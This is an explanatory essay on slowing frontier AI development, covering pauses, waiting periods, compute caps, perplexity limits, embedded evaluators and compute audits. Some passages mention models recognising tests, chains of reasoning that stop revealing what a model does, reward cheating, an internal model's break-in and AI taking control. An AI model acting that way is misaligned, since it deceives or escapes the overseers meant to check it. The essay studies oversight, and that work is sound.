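A shared trigger also makes false alarms more disruptive, because each one stops every company. Suppose five developers each test four models a year, and a harmless model fails 2% of the time. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. Making the tests harder to fail would reduce false alarms, but dangerous models would also pass more often. Alaga and Schuett want pauses to be rare because pauses are so intrusive, but they don't specify an exact threshold.

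They also don't specify which models count as similar, though they mention design, size, training data and computing power as possible criteria. This question has probably become harder to answer since 2023. Models get better at breaking into software partly by getting better at writing it, so if one company's model fails a safety test for cyberattacks, every rival with a strong coding model has a similar one. A pause meant to be narrow could then stop most frontier work.

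### Who would make them stop

In the loosest version of the scheme, pausing is voluntary and a developer that carries on risks only public criticism. It could avoid even that by not disclosing a failed test. This version had a rough trial in August 2026, when OpenAI published its warning about Astra and, as far as Axios reported, paused alone. The public warning was not enough to start a joint pause, but that doesn't prove much, because OpenAI's rivals had promised nothing and may not have had such a capable model.

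Developers could instead agree beforehand to stop under certain conditions. Each would then know what the others had promised, and a binding contract could penalize a company for breaking its word. The main legal obstacle is antitrust law, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back their products. Companies would also have different incentives to honor the agreement. A company that has fallen behind loses little from a pause and might welcome one, while the leader has an incentive to argue that a rival's failed test is no reason for it to stop.

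In another version, a single auditor tests several developers' models, and the developers all agree to pause if any model fails. Everyone faces the same tests, and rivals don't have to exchange sensitive information directly. Alaga and Schuett think involving a third party could avoid some of the antitrust problems. However, one badly designed test could miss the same danger at every company, or make them all pause unnecessarily. The auditor would also depend on the developers for access, and unless the law requires them to take part, the developers could leave when the contract ends.

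The strictest version would legally require companies to test and pause. Officials could fine any company that refused, including one that would never have joined voluntarily. But legislators would have to define what counts as a failed test and a similar model, which researchers have not managed to do. Any definition might also be out of date by the time it took effect, and a national law would leave foreign developers free to continue.

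### Pausing and pacing

*Pacing* slows the growth of AI capability without halting it, and can start before any model has failed a test. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a certain level of capability. The paper was published by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that also published Westover's objections to safety cases.

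One argument for pacing is that nobody knows when extra time will be most useful. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* warns that developers who stop completely might do so too early, when safety work achieves relatively little, and would learn less about when the critical period will come. It favors adjustable measures, such as a cap that rises at a chosen rate or a tax that officials can raise.

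This flexibility makes pacing harder to enforce. Inspectors can check fairly easily whether a data centre is running at all, but a company allowed to do some research can hide prohibited research among its permitted work. Lifland (2026) therefore argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any pacing rule short of switching off the chips needs verified reports of how companies use them.

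Amodei favours pacing but calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, doesn't want to lose AI's benefits, and believes that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop building it if the company no longer believed this.

### What Anthropic promised and what others supported

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei proposed three steps.

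1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, taking seriously how hard it is to check that everyone complies.

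Anthropic committed only to the first step, and had begun working with such evaluators by the time of Amodei's second essay in November. It can't complete the others alone, because the second requires cooperation from its competitors and the third requires government action. Amodei also expects some useful forms of coordination among competitors to be legally difficult without government help.

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis soon voiced support for the call to slow down. Such support doesn't commit a company to any date, length of delay or outside judge. Unless somebody turns it into an agreement, its main effect is to let rivals know that a proposal for one would be considered.

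Anthropic has gone a little further on its own. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would experiment with a 14-day waiting period before using certain new models to improve the capabilities of future ones. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. No incident had forced the delay.

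### Waiting periods

Amodei wants American law to impose a waiting period before a developer can use a new, markedly more capable frontier model to enhance the capabilities of future ones. The period would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls this promising but recommends a longer period.

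Amodei presents the waiting period as a way to draw a line between different uses of AI in AI research. AI companies have used models for years to write code that filters data or to make calculations on their chips more efficient, and few people consider this dangerous. At the other extreme, a model builds its successor, which builds the next one, without any person intervening or understanding what happened. Under a waiting period, developers could go on automating research, but only with models they had already had a few months to study.

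The clock starts when a company finishes training a sufficiently advanced model, so someone has to decide which models qualify. Anthropic's experiment covers each model that "advances the frontier". A company could avoid such a rule by improving its model in many small steps, none large enough to count. If each of ten updates made the model 5% better on some measure, the final version would be 63% better than the original.

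The rule also has to define the forbidden use. Researchers could describe an experiment as safety work even if it also made models more capable, or secretly run the new model on chips that nobody monitors. If the rule covers only the developer's own staff, a rival could buy access to the model on release day and use it for AI research before the developer is allowed to. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) therefore considers a uniform rule that would also apply outside the company.

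They also distinguish a lag from a freeze. Under a three-month lag, researchers may use only models that are three months old, or no more capable than the company's models were three months ago, so the permitted level keeps rising. Under a freeze, they may not use any model above a fixed level of capability. A freeze is stricter, but it requires a measure of capability that companies can't easily manipulate.

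A lag slows a developer more when models are improving faster. Suppose AI assistance doubles the speed of research every six months. A developer restricted to models from 75 days ago would work at about 75% of the speed it could otherwise reach. If the speed doubled every month, the same developer would work at 18%. With a 14-day lag, the figures are 95% and 73%. The true effect would be smaller, because slower research would also lengthen the doubling time. But a waiting period would slow progress most during a runaway acceleration, when people would most need the time.

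### Compute caps

A compute cap limits the share of a developer's computing power that may go to making AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) analyses a cap of 15% starting in January 2027. The cap would apply even if no one had found a dangerous model, which answers Westover's objection that safety cases slow development too late.

The cap covers experiments on better algorithms and data, the training of more capable models, and the agents that help with either. Larsen and Dean count any work that makes models more capable as capabilities research, even if it also makes them safer. This prevents companies from relabelling capabilities research as safety work, but it also discourages safety research that happens to improve a model.

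Their example shows what a company might do with the chips it frees.

| Use of computing power | Before | After a reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Filters against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

In this example, which does not describe a real company, a cap might hurt developers less than a pause, because customers would pay for most of the freed computing power. A developer would lose some speed but could sell more of what it already had.

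A company could evade the cap by outsourcing its capabilities research to another firm, so that the work doesn't appear in its own accounts, or by classifying the research as something else. In the full version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, on the project's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) warn that both can happen without deliberate deception, since staff under pressure to meet a target will tend to resolve doubtful cases in their own favour. They propose that each report describe a random sample of the projects that a company says are unrelated to capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be included.

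A more basic weakness is that a cap on computing power doesn't stop researchers from finding more efficient methods, which let them do more with the permitted share. The total number of chips also grows. If a company cuts the share for capabilities research from 66% to 15% but doubles its total computing power every year, that research will have as much computing power as before in a little over two years. Regulators could lower the percentage as the total rises, but a fixed cap gives most of its benefit early.

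*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of the tasks that AI can complete as growing in proportion to the growth of computing power, so halving the growth of computing power halves the growth of task length. A fixed-percentage cap cuts computing power once but leaves its growth rate unchanged, so in this model it wouldn't change the growth rate of task length either. The model excludes runaway software improvement, which is what many supporters of a cap fear most.

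Some evidence suggests that restricting research chips would slow developers down. METR attributed about 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the company would have had a strong reason to add chips as its researchers became more productive, because they could test more ideas. After allowing for those extra chips, Tadepalli puts AI's share below half. If that is right, withholding chips would remove much of the speed that agents seem to provide.

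The computing power for more safety research could come from customers instead of capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) extends the economic analysis of AI races by allowing a regulator to make this transfer. The regulator can reduce customers' service and delay new capabilities only by limited amounts. In Gan's analysis, taking computing power from customers and doing most of the extra safety work early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the original chance is lower. In both cases, this does almost as well as the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research.

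This is a useful warning about the table above, where most of the freed chips go to customers. A cap gives society time, but it doesn't ensure that anyone uses the time for safety. Gan's result is weaker evidence against a long slowdown, because the regulator in the model can't impose one.

elifland and romeo slightly prefer caps to waiting periods, though they say they may well change their minds. Ignoring politics, they would use both, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag has more effect later. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic would rather block the internal use of new models than move computing power around.

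### Limits based on perplexity

OpenAI prefers limits on what the models themselves can do. On 22 November its chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed that developers measure this by *perplexity*, which shows how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text. Mathematically, perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, the average prediction error that METR used to measure the acceleration in pretraining:

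perplexity = e^loss

According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's code, or a perplexity of 2.7. This means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 2.7 tokens. A perplexity of 1 would mean that it always predicted the next token with certainty. Models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1.

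Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be. He also expects models to get better at recognising tests and today's main auditing methods to become less reliable. He proposes that developers set a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is finding a replacement for reading a model's written reasoning, since that reasoning may stop revealing what the model is doing.

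Such a limit could take effect before training starts, because developers can usually forecast the final loss of a large training run from smaller ones. But they would have to agree on the limit soon, because at the pace Cotra and Denain found since February, the loss falls from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months.

Limiting perplexity also has an advantage over counting chips. If a new method produces a better model from the same computing power, the model's perplexity falls, so the limit still applies. Mowshowitz quotes a METR staff member who thinks this makes perplexity a better basis for pacing, since efficiency gains seem to explain much of the recent acceleration.

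But companies' loss figures are not directly comparable, because their software can split text into tokens differently. Suppose one company's software treats a certain word as a single token, and its model gives that token a probability of 0.25. The loss is 1.39. Another company's software splits the same word into two tokens, and its model gives each a probability of 0.5. The second model also gives the whole word a probability of 0.25, but its loss per token is only 0.69. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look much closer to a simple limit on loss per token.

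OpenAI employees replied that this would not be hard to adjust for, and that measuring the loss per character would mostly correct for it. A harder problem is that each company tests its models on its own private code. A shared test would need text that every company could use but none had trained on, and probably an outsider to keep that text secret.

A company could also manipulate the score. In a reply to Davidmanheim, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a developer could easily make a model worse at predicting text while hardly affecting the abilities the developer cares about, for example by training it to do badly on the kind of code in the test. Davidmanheim agreed that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but thought perplexity was harder to manipulate than most alternatives.

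The most serious weakness of a perplexity limit is that perplexity measures only pretraining, so developers could still make large gains through later training. According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan warned that developers would respond with more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Models trained that way have sometimes earned rewards by cheating. Pachocki also proposed using other measurements, but has not specified them.

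On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed the shared thresholds as part of a broader appeal to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow.

The two executives wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to say the same. But they did not specify the first limit, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that did not. For now, a rival can therefore agree with everything they wrote without changing its plans.

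### How much time each measure would buy

The AI Futures Project has tried to estimate how long some of these measures would delay dangerous AI. For waiting periods, it uses a computer model of AI development to compare when milestones would be reached with and without a waiting period. The milestones include the full automation of AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Main assumption | Estimated delay |
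|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model | About 2 months to automated AI research, 3.5 to 5 months to automated white-collar work |
| Waiting period of 14 days | Stays in force throughout the acceleration | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks |
| One six-week pretraining delay | Other research continues | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
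| Compute cap of 15% | Starts in January 2027 | About a year to an "intelligence explosion", when AI research accelerates sharply |
| Limit based on perplexity | Nobody has set a number | No estimate |

The estimates for waiting periods and the pretraining delay are medians of widely varying results. Lifland thinks it is generous to assume that a waiting period would cover every small improvement, so a rule with a looser definition would delay progress less. The later milestone is delayed more because the developer has to wait again with each new model.

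The figure for Anthropic's six-week delay looks surprisingly small. The company's researchers kept working, so they could presumably start the postponed run with better methods than they had six weeks earlier. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. A 14-day wait would have a larger effect in the long run than the one-time six-week delay because the company would repeat it after each major model.

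Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He may be right that a delay of that length matters a lot to Anthropic's competitive position, even if it hardly affects when AI research becomes fully automated. This is a good reason for companies to coordinate, since one that slows down alone can lose much of its lead while delaying full automation by only a few days. But Anthropic wanted the six weeks mainly for security and alignment, and a delay that prevented the theft of a model's weights could be worthwhile even if it slowed nobody else.

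Larsen and Dean call their estimate of a year for the compute cap rough. A formula that Tadepalli uses, from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, helps to explain why a cap might have such a large effect:

research progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

A cap on computing power for capabilities research delays progress more when AI agents have taken over more of the work. Suppose a cap cuts the share of computing power for this research from 66% to 15%, leaving 23% of the original amount. If the same people still do all the work, research continues at 51% of its old speed, and a year of progress takes almost two years. If agents do the work and run on the same chips, labour also falls to 23%, and so does the speed of research. A year of progress then takes more than four years.

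All these figures assume that the leading companies obey the rules. If only Anthropic waits 14 days and another company is ahead, the wait won't delay the full automation of AI research. The forecasters also want AI development to slow down, but this doesn't seem to have made them exaggerate, since they estimated only two or three days for Anthropic's voluntary delay.

### One or two years, or many

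Amodei believes that even an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. In his second essay, he writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks this would take many years, and doubts that anyone is just a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even if companies use AI to speed up the research.

Part of the disagreement is about how small a risk is small enough. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% with no extra time, and each additional year of safety work halves it. After two years, the chance would be 5%. Amodei could fairly call that a great reduction, but somebody who agreed with him about the science and wanted the chance to be below one in a thousand would need eight years.

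They also disagree about the science. Amodei thinks researchers can learn much of what they need to know from present models, and mainly lack time to study them. But if aligning superintelligence depends on discoveries that nobody can yet describe, an extra year might produce only better methods for models that people already control fairly well. Stein-Perlman adds that even if continuing would be safe, nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it would be. A pause that ended only with such evidence could last much longer than its supporters expected.

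Amodei's proposal would probably not provide the time he asks for. Lifland estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay automated AI research by about two months, and that Anthropic's trial would delay it by two weeks. To gain a year, regulators would have to use their power to lengthen the waiting period, or combine it with a stronger measure. Of the measures with an estimate, only the 15% cap comes close to a year's delay.

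Larsen and Dean expect that even this would most likely not be enough to prevent AI from taking control. They would use the year to set up a more durable international agreement. Lifland would go further and pause research on more capable AI as soon as possible while governments negotiate. He thinks international coordination is likely to be necessary because the American lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown he wants. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing.

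A developer that expects to need a slowdown of only one or two years should spend nearly all of that time on alignment research. If it expects to need ten, it should devote much of the first year to making a longer slowdown possible, including by developing ways to check that rivals comply. It could do some of both, but companies and governments would have to start the political work before anyone knew whether the research was succeeding.

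## Checking that rivals keep their word

A developer that hears a rival promise to slow down has to decide how far to believe it. In the stag hunt between two AI developers, being careful paid only if the rival was more than 50% likely to be careful too. Suppose a developer puts that chance at 40%, and the rival then announces that it is holding back. A careful rival would certainly announce this, but a careless one probably would too, since it costs almost nothing. If careless rivals do so 90% of the time, the chance that this rival is careful is now

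0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 43%

After the rival's promise alone, the chance that it is being careful is 40%, which is too low to change what the developer does. Suppose an inspector then visits the rival, and passes 95% of careful companies and 20% of careless ones. If the rival passes, the chance that it is careful rises to 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.12), or 76%, and the developer does better by being careful too. An inspector who makes some mistakes can therefore still be useful, but one who passed 80% of careless companies would raise the chance only to 44%.

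### Done, sound and stopped

An inspector might confirm that a company assessed a risk, that the assessment was sound, or that the company has stopped the work it promised to stop. These checks require very different amounts of access.

If a company publishes a risk assessment, anyone can confirm that it did one, but not necessarily that the assessment is sound. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found the evidence inadequate. According to the review, Anthropic's models had become too good for most of its tests of autonomy, so the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating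 it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of its own tests of the model.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was a speedup of just under 2 times, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. A rival who read only the public version would have been more reassured than the evidence justified.

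A promise to stop work is the hardest to check, because the inspector has to show that something isn't happening anywhere. Reading a company's risk report closely doesn't help if the company is training a forbidden model in a data centre the inspector doesn't know about.

### Evaluators inside the company

Until recently, outside testers often got a model only when it was finished, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on how a company works, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and testing the model alone can't reveal that. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a developer with access like an employee's, so they can watch training and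 question the staff.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team this kind of access. The team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues working on alignment.

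A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with four groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a narrower job. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will help monitor and debug training runs.

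| | METR at Anthropic | The four groups at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, records and tools for each task |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices in general | One or two set subjects for each group |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Broader: confidential or other non-public information |
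| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| How it could end | Anthropic can withdraw its permission | At least two of the pilots expire after weeks or months |

Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of groups but thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract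 work, since OpenAI's researchers will be the main readers of its findings.

Two of the conditions could matter a great deal. Apollo Research may not publish what employees tell it, such as that a team skipped a safety check, unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Such a model was mainly responsible for the July break-in, so Transluce could not tell the public what it found about a similar break-in. Its complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

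These groups can at least tell the public what they were unable to see or publish, a right that has already proved useful at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes METR's study of how much AI speeds up the company's research, which took 11 weeks and included about 15 interviews. The study began before the October arrangement, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it. Lorica notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the tests. Readers can't examine the redacted evidence to decide which estimate to believe, but METR could tell them how much was missing.

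### Evaluators and bank examiners

Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The examiners likewise see much that the public doesn't, and stay long enough to learn how the bank works.

American bank examiners have legal powers that evaluators at AI companies lack. They can demand a bank's records and question its officers under oath. Their agencies can fine the bank, order it to stop an unsafe practice or remove its managers, and the bank can't refuse to be examined. An evaluator at an AI company can ask for a document and, if the company refuses, tell the public. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that METR is not, because it has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges also points to METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to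 employees of AI companies. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people in charge of a company's books would normally have to leave the audit to someone else.

METR's record suggests that these ties have not made it a rubber stamp. It criticised the February risk report, and METR says one of its staff found several new vulnerabilities while spending three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. METR also publishes its conclusions, whereas American law keeps most findings by bank examiners secret. A rival company may therefore learn more from METR than one bank learns from another's examiner.

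Legal powers are also useless if nobody uses them. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors at the Federal Reserve.

A company's power to end the arrangement remains a serious weakness, because the company has most reason to use it just before breaking a promise. Throwing METR out would at least warn every rival. A six-week pilot gives no such warning, because the company can wait for it to expire and start the doubtful work the following month. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. An open-ended arrangement that required a public explanation whenever it ended would be safer.

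Bank supervisors and embedded evaluators are also funded differently. Many American banks pay fees towards their supervision, and a bank can sometimes change its regulator by changing its charter, but it can choose only among government agencies. Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as another of its evaluators and pays it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, though OpenAI pays for the computing power and approves the staff Transluce sends. Amodei now wants legislation to cover embedded evaluators, which could give them some of the powers they lack.

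### Accounting for every chip

Six people in an office can't see whether a company has stopped restricted work in all its data centres. *Verified compute allocation disclosures* are meant to solve this problem. The company regularly reports how it uses its computing power, and an independent auditor checks the report. Larsen and Dean propose three steps.

1. **Log.** The company records every job on its chips, with the number of chip-hours and details such as who ran it and which model it used.
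2. **Classify.** AI and human reviewers sort the jobs into serving customers, filters against misuse, capabilities research, other research and idle chips. They convert different kinds of chip into a common unit, so that an hour on a fast one counts for more.
3. **Disclose.** The company publishes the share that each category used.

According to Lifland, the auditor must then confirm that the chips it can see are doing what the company claims and that there are no others elsewhere.

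Lifland argues that nearly every limit on the inputs to AI research, even one that doesn't mention computing power, depends on this kind of accounting, because a company could break it on chips that nobody is watching. To enforce a waiting period, the auditor has to know that no internal job is running the new model. If developers need approval before a training run, the auditor has to rule out an unapproved run in every data centre. A rule that every agent must have a monitor fails if the company can switch the monitor off on hidden chips.

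The claim is strongest for compute caps, which nobody could enforce without such figures. For safeguards, Larsen and Dean call the disclosures highly desirable rather than essential. A promise not to release a model needs no chip accounting, since customers would notice a release.

In Larsen and Dean's example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its computing power to 19%. If it has a million identical chips, the cut frees 450,000 of them, and an auditor has to find out how they are now used. Most should be serving customers, whose share rises from 19% to 51%, an increase of 320,000 chips. The auditor can compare this increase with the company's bills to customers. If customers are using about as much as before, the company needs a good explanation for those 320,000 chips.

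The company could cheat in several ways.

| What the company does | Chips really used for capabilities research | Excess over the declared 190,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels half of its capabilities-free "other research" falsely | 245,000 | 29% |
| Runs 100,000 undeclared chips | 290,000 | 53% |
| Trains on a fifth of the output it produces for customers, and leaves this out | About 292,000 | 54% |

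A tighter limit makes each hidden chip more valuable to a developer that cheats, so the auditor has to search harder as the limit falls. Before the cut, 100,000 hidden chips would have added only 16% to capabilities research. Records of chip sales, electricity bills and cloud providers' invoices would all help the auditor find hidden chips.

Spot checks are needed to catch mislabelled work. If 5% of the projects in a category have the wrong label, an auditor who examines 50 at random has a 92% chance of finding at least one. But if the company hides all its forbidden research in a single project among a thousand, the chance of finding it is only 5%, so it makes sense to check large projects more often, as Larsen and Dean propose.

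A company can also move work off its own chips. Lifland gives the example of a developer that obeys a limit on its own models but uses another company's model for its research. The forbidden work then appears in the other company's accounts as service to a customer. An auditor who sees only one company's accounts would miss it, so auditors would have to share information or cover both companies. Some of these problems may have better solutions than those proposed so far. Larsen and Dean published their plan quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and they are not very confident in any particular detail.

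### What a rival should not learn

A disclosure that reassures a rival about safety can also reveal how close the race is, and in some models of a race, teams take more risk when they know this. METR's main finding, that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice the earlier rate, is a warning to the public, but OpenAI can also use it to judge how fast its competitor is moving.

Anthropic's redactions were meant to withhold details that could speed up other developers. After a British House of Commons committee asked about them, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. The committee therefore knows no more about the evidence than a rival does. Outsiders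 cannot repeat a study whose evidence is secret, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a related concern from Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, who said that repeatable tests matter alongside access.

A company could avoid part of this trade-off by separating the facts that show whether it kept a promise from those that would help a competitor.

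| Fact | Who could have it |
|---|---|
| Who assessed the risk, what they concluded and whether redactions weakened the evidence | Everyone |
| Whether capabilities research stayed under the agreed limit | Everyone, as a yes or no |
| The exact share of computing power in each category | Everyone, if the company accepts that rivals will see its priorities |
| The number and location of its chips | The auditor |
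| Model designs, training methods and the scores of unreleased models | The auditor |
| Security holes | The auditor, at least until the company has fixed them |

A yes or no is enough for a rival that only wants to know whether to keep its own side of a bargain, and it doesn't reveal whether the other company is a month ahead or a year behind. Lifland would also like the shares to be public, but considers that less necessary than having someone verify them.

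If an auditor checks the promise, the rival has to trust the auditor instead of the company. METR is now working with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle tell each whether the other was keeping a promise without passing on any figures. It would also attract spies, because it would hold secrets from both. Two companies that didn't trust a common auditor could each appoint their own, give both auditors the same access, and act only on an answer that both had signed.

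## Laws, liability and competition rules

An auditor who finds that a company has broken a promise can usually do little more than report it publicly. A law can impose a fine or an order to stop, and it also covers companies that made no promises. Whether a law makes developers consider catastrophic risks before a breakthrough depends on when its duties begin.

| Rule | Before training | Before internal use | Before release | After harm |
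|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its safety code | Notice of a large model, forecasts of future risk | Lighter tests at points set in advance | Full risk assessment | Incident report, possible fine |
| California's SB 53 | Nothing specific | A published policy on internal risks | A published report on the model | Incident report, possible fine |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Nothing specific | Much as in California | Much as in California | Faster incident report, possible fine |
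| White House Accord (voluntary) | Nothing specific | Monitoring from training onwards | The same monitoring, with an outside audit | Repair of known faults |
| Amodei's proposal | Risk assessment | Risk assessment | Mandatory testing | Disclosure of serious incidents |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | A ban on superintelligence | The same ban | The same ban | Not its main purpose |
| Liability | The prospect of damages | The prospect of damages | The prospect of damages | Damages |

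All three laws require the most of developers at release. This timing is suited to preventing misuse by the public, but it leaves developers fairly free in the months before release, when a thief could copy the weights or the model could help build its successor.

### Three laws on frontier models

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10²⁵ operations in training, for a model on the EU market | More than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties also require annual revenue above $500 million | As in California |
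| Duty | Test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, guard against theft | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model, report critical incidents | Similar |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Status in December 2026 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

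An operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each averaging 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would reach the European threshold in about 29 days and the American threshold in about 290 days.

Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer that knows its model will cross the threshold has two weeks to notify the European Commission. Companies book computing power well ahead, so they often know this before training ends. From the notice alone, officials learn only that a large model is coming.

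The more useful early duties are in the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025. A company can show that it complies with the Act by signing the code or by other means. Signatories agree to do the following.

1. Define levels of risk, and estimate when they will build a model that exceeds the highest level they have reached so far.
2. Run lighter tests at points chosen in advance, such as a certain amount of training or the day a new group of people gets access.
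3. Fully assess four dangers before release: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
4. Continue developing, releasing or using the model only if they judge the risks acceptable.

The last commitment is close to the central issue in this debate because it applies to development as well as release. The company still decides what is acceptable, but must explain its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office.

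Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. Mowshowitz noted in *The Week in AI Governance* that xAI accepted only the safety chapter and that Meta was the only company to refuse outright. Meta still has to obey the Act itself.

The main gap in Europe's rules concerns models that aren't sold there. The Act exempts research and development on a model before it reaches the market, so a developer that used a model only for its own research in California might never have to give the EU an assessment. A related problem is that the Act defines a "serious incident" in terms of AI *systems*, meaning finished products, rather than the models inside them. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues for reading the definition in light of its purpose, because a literal reading could defeat the aim of sharing information between companies and government.

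California nearly adopted a rule that applied earlier, before a model was trained. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to first have a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which mostly requires transparency from developers.

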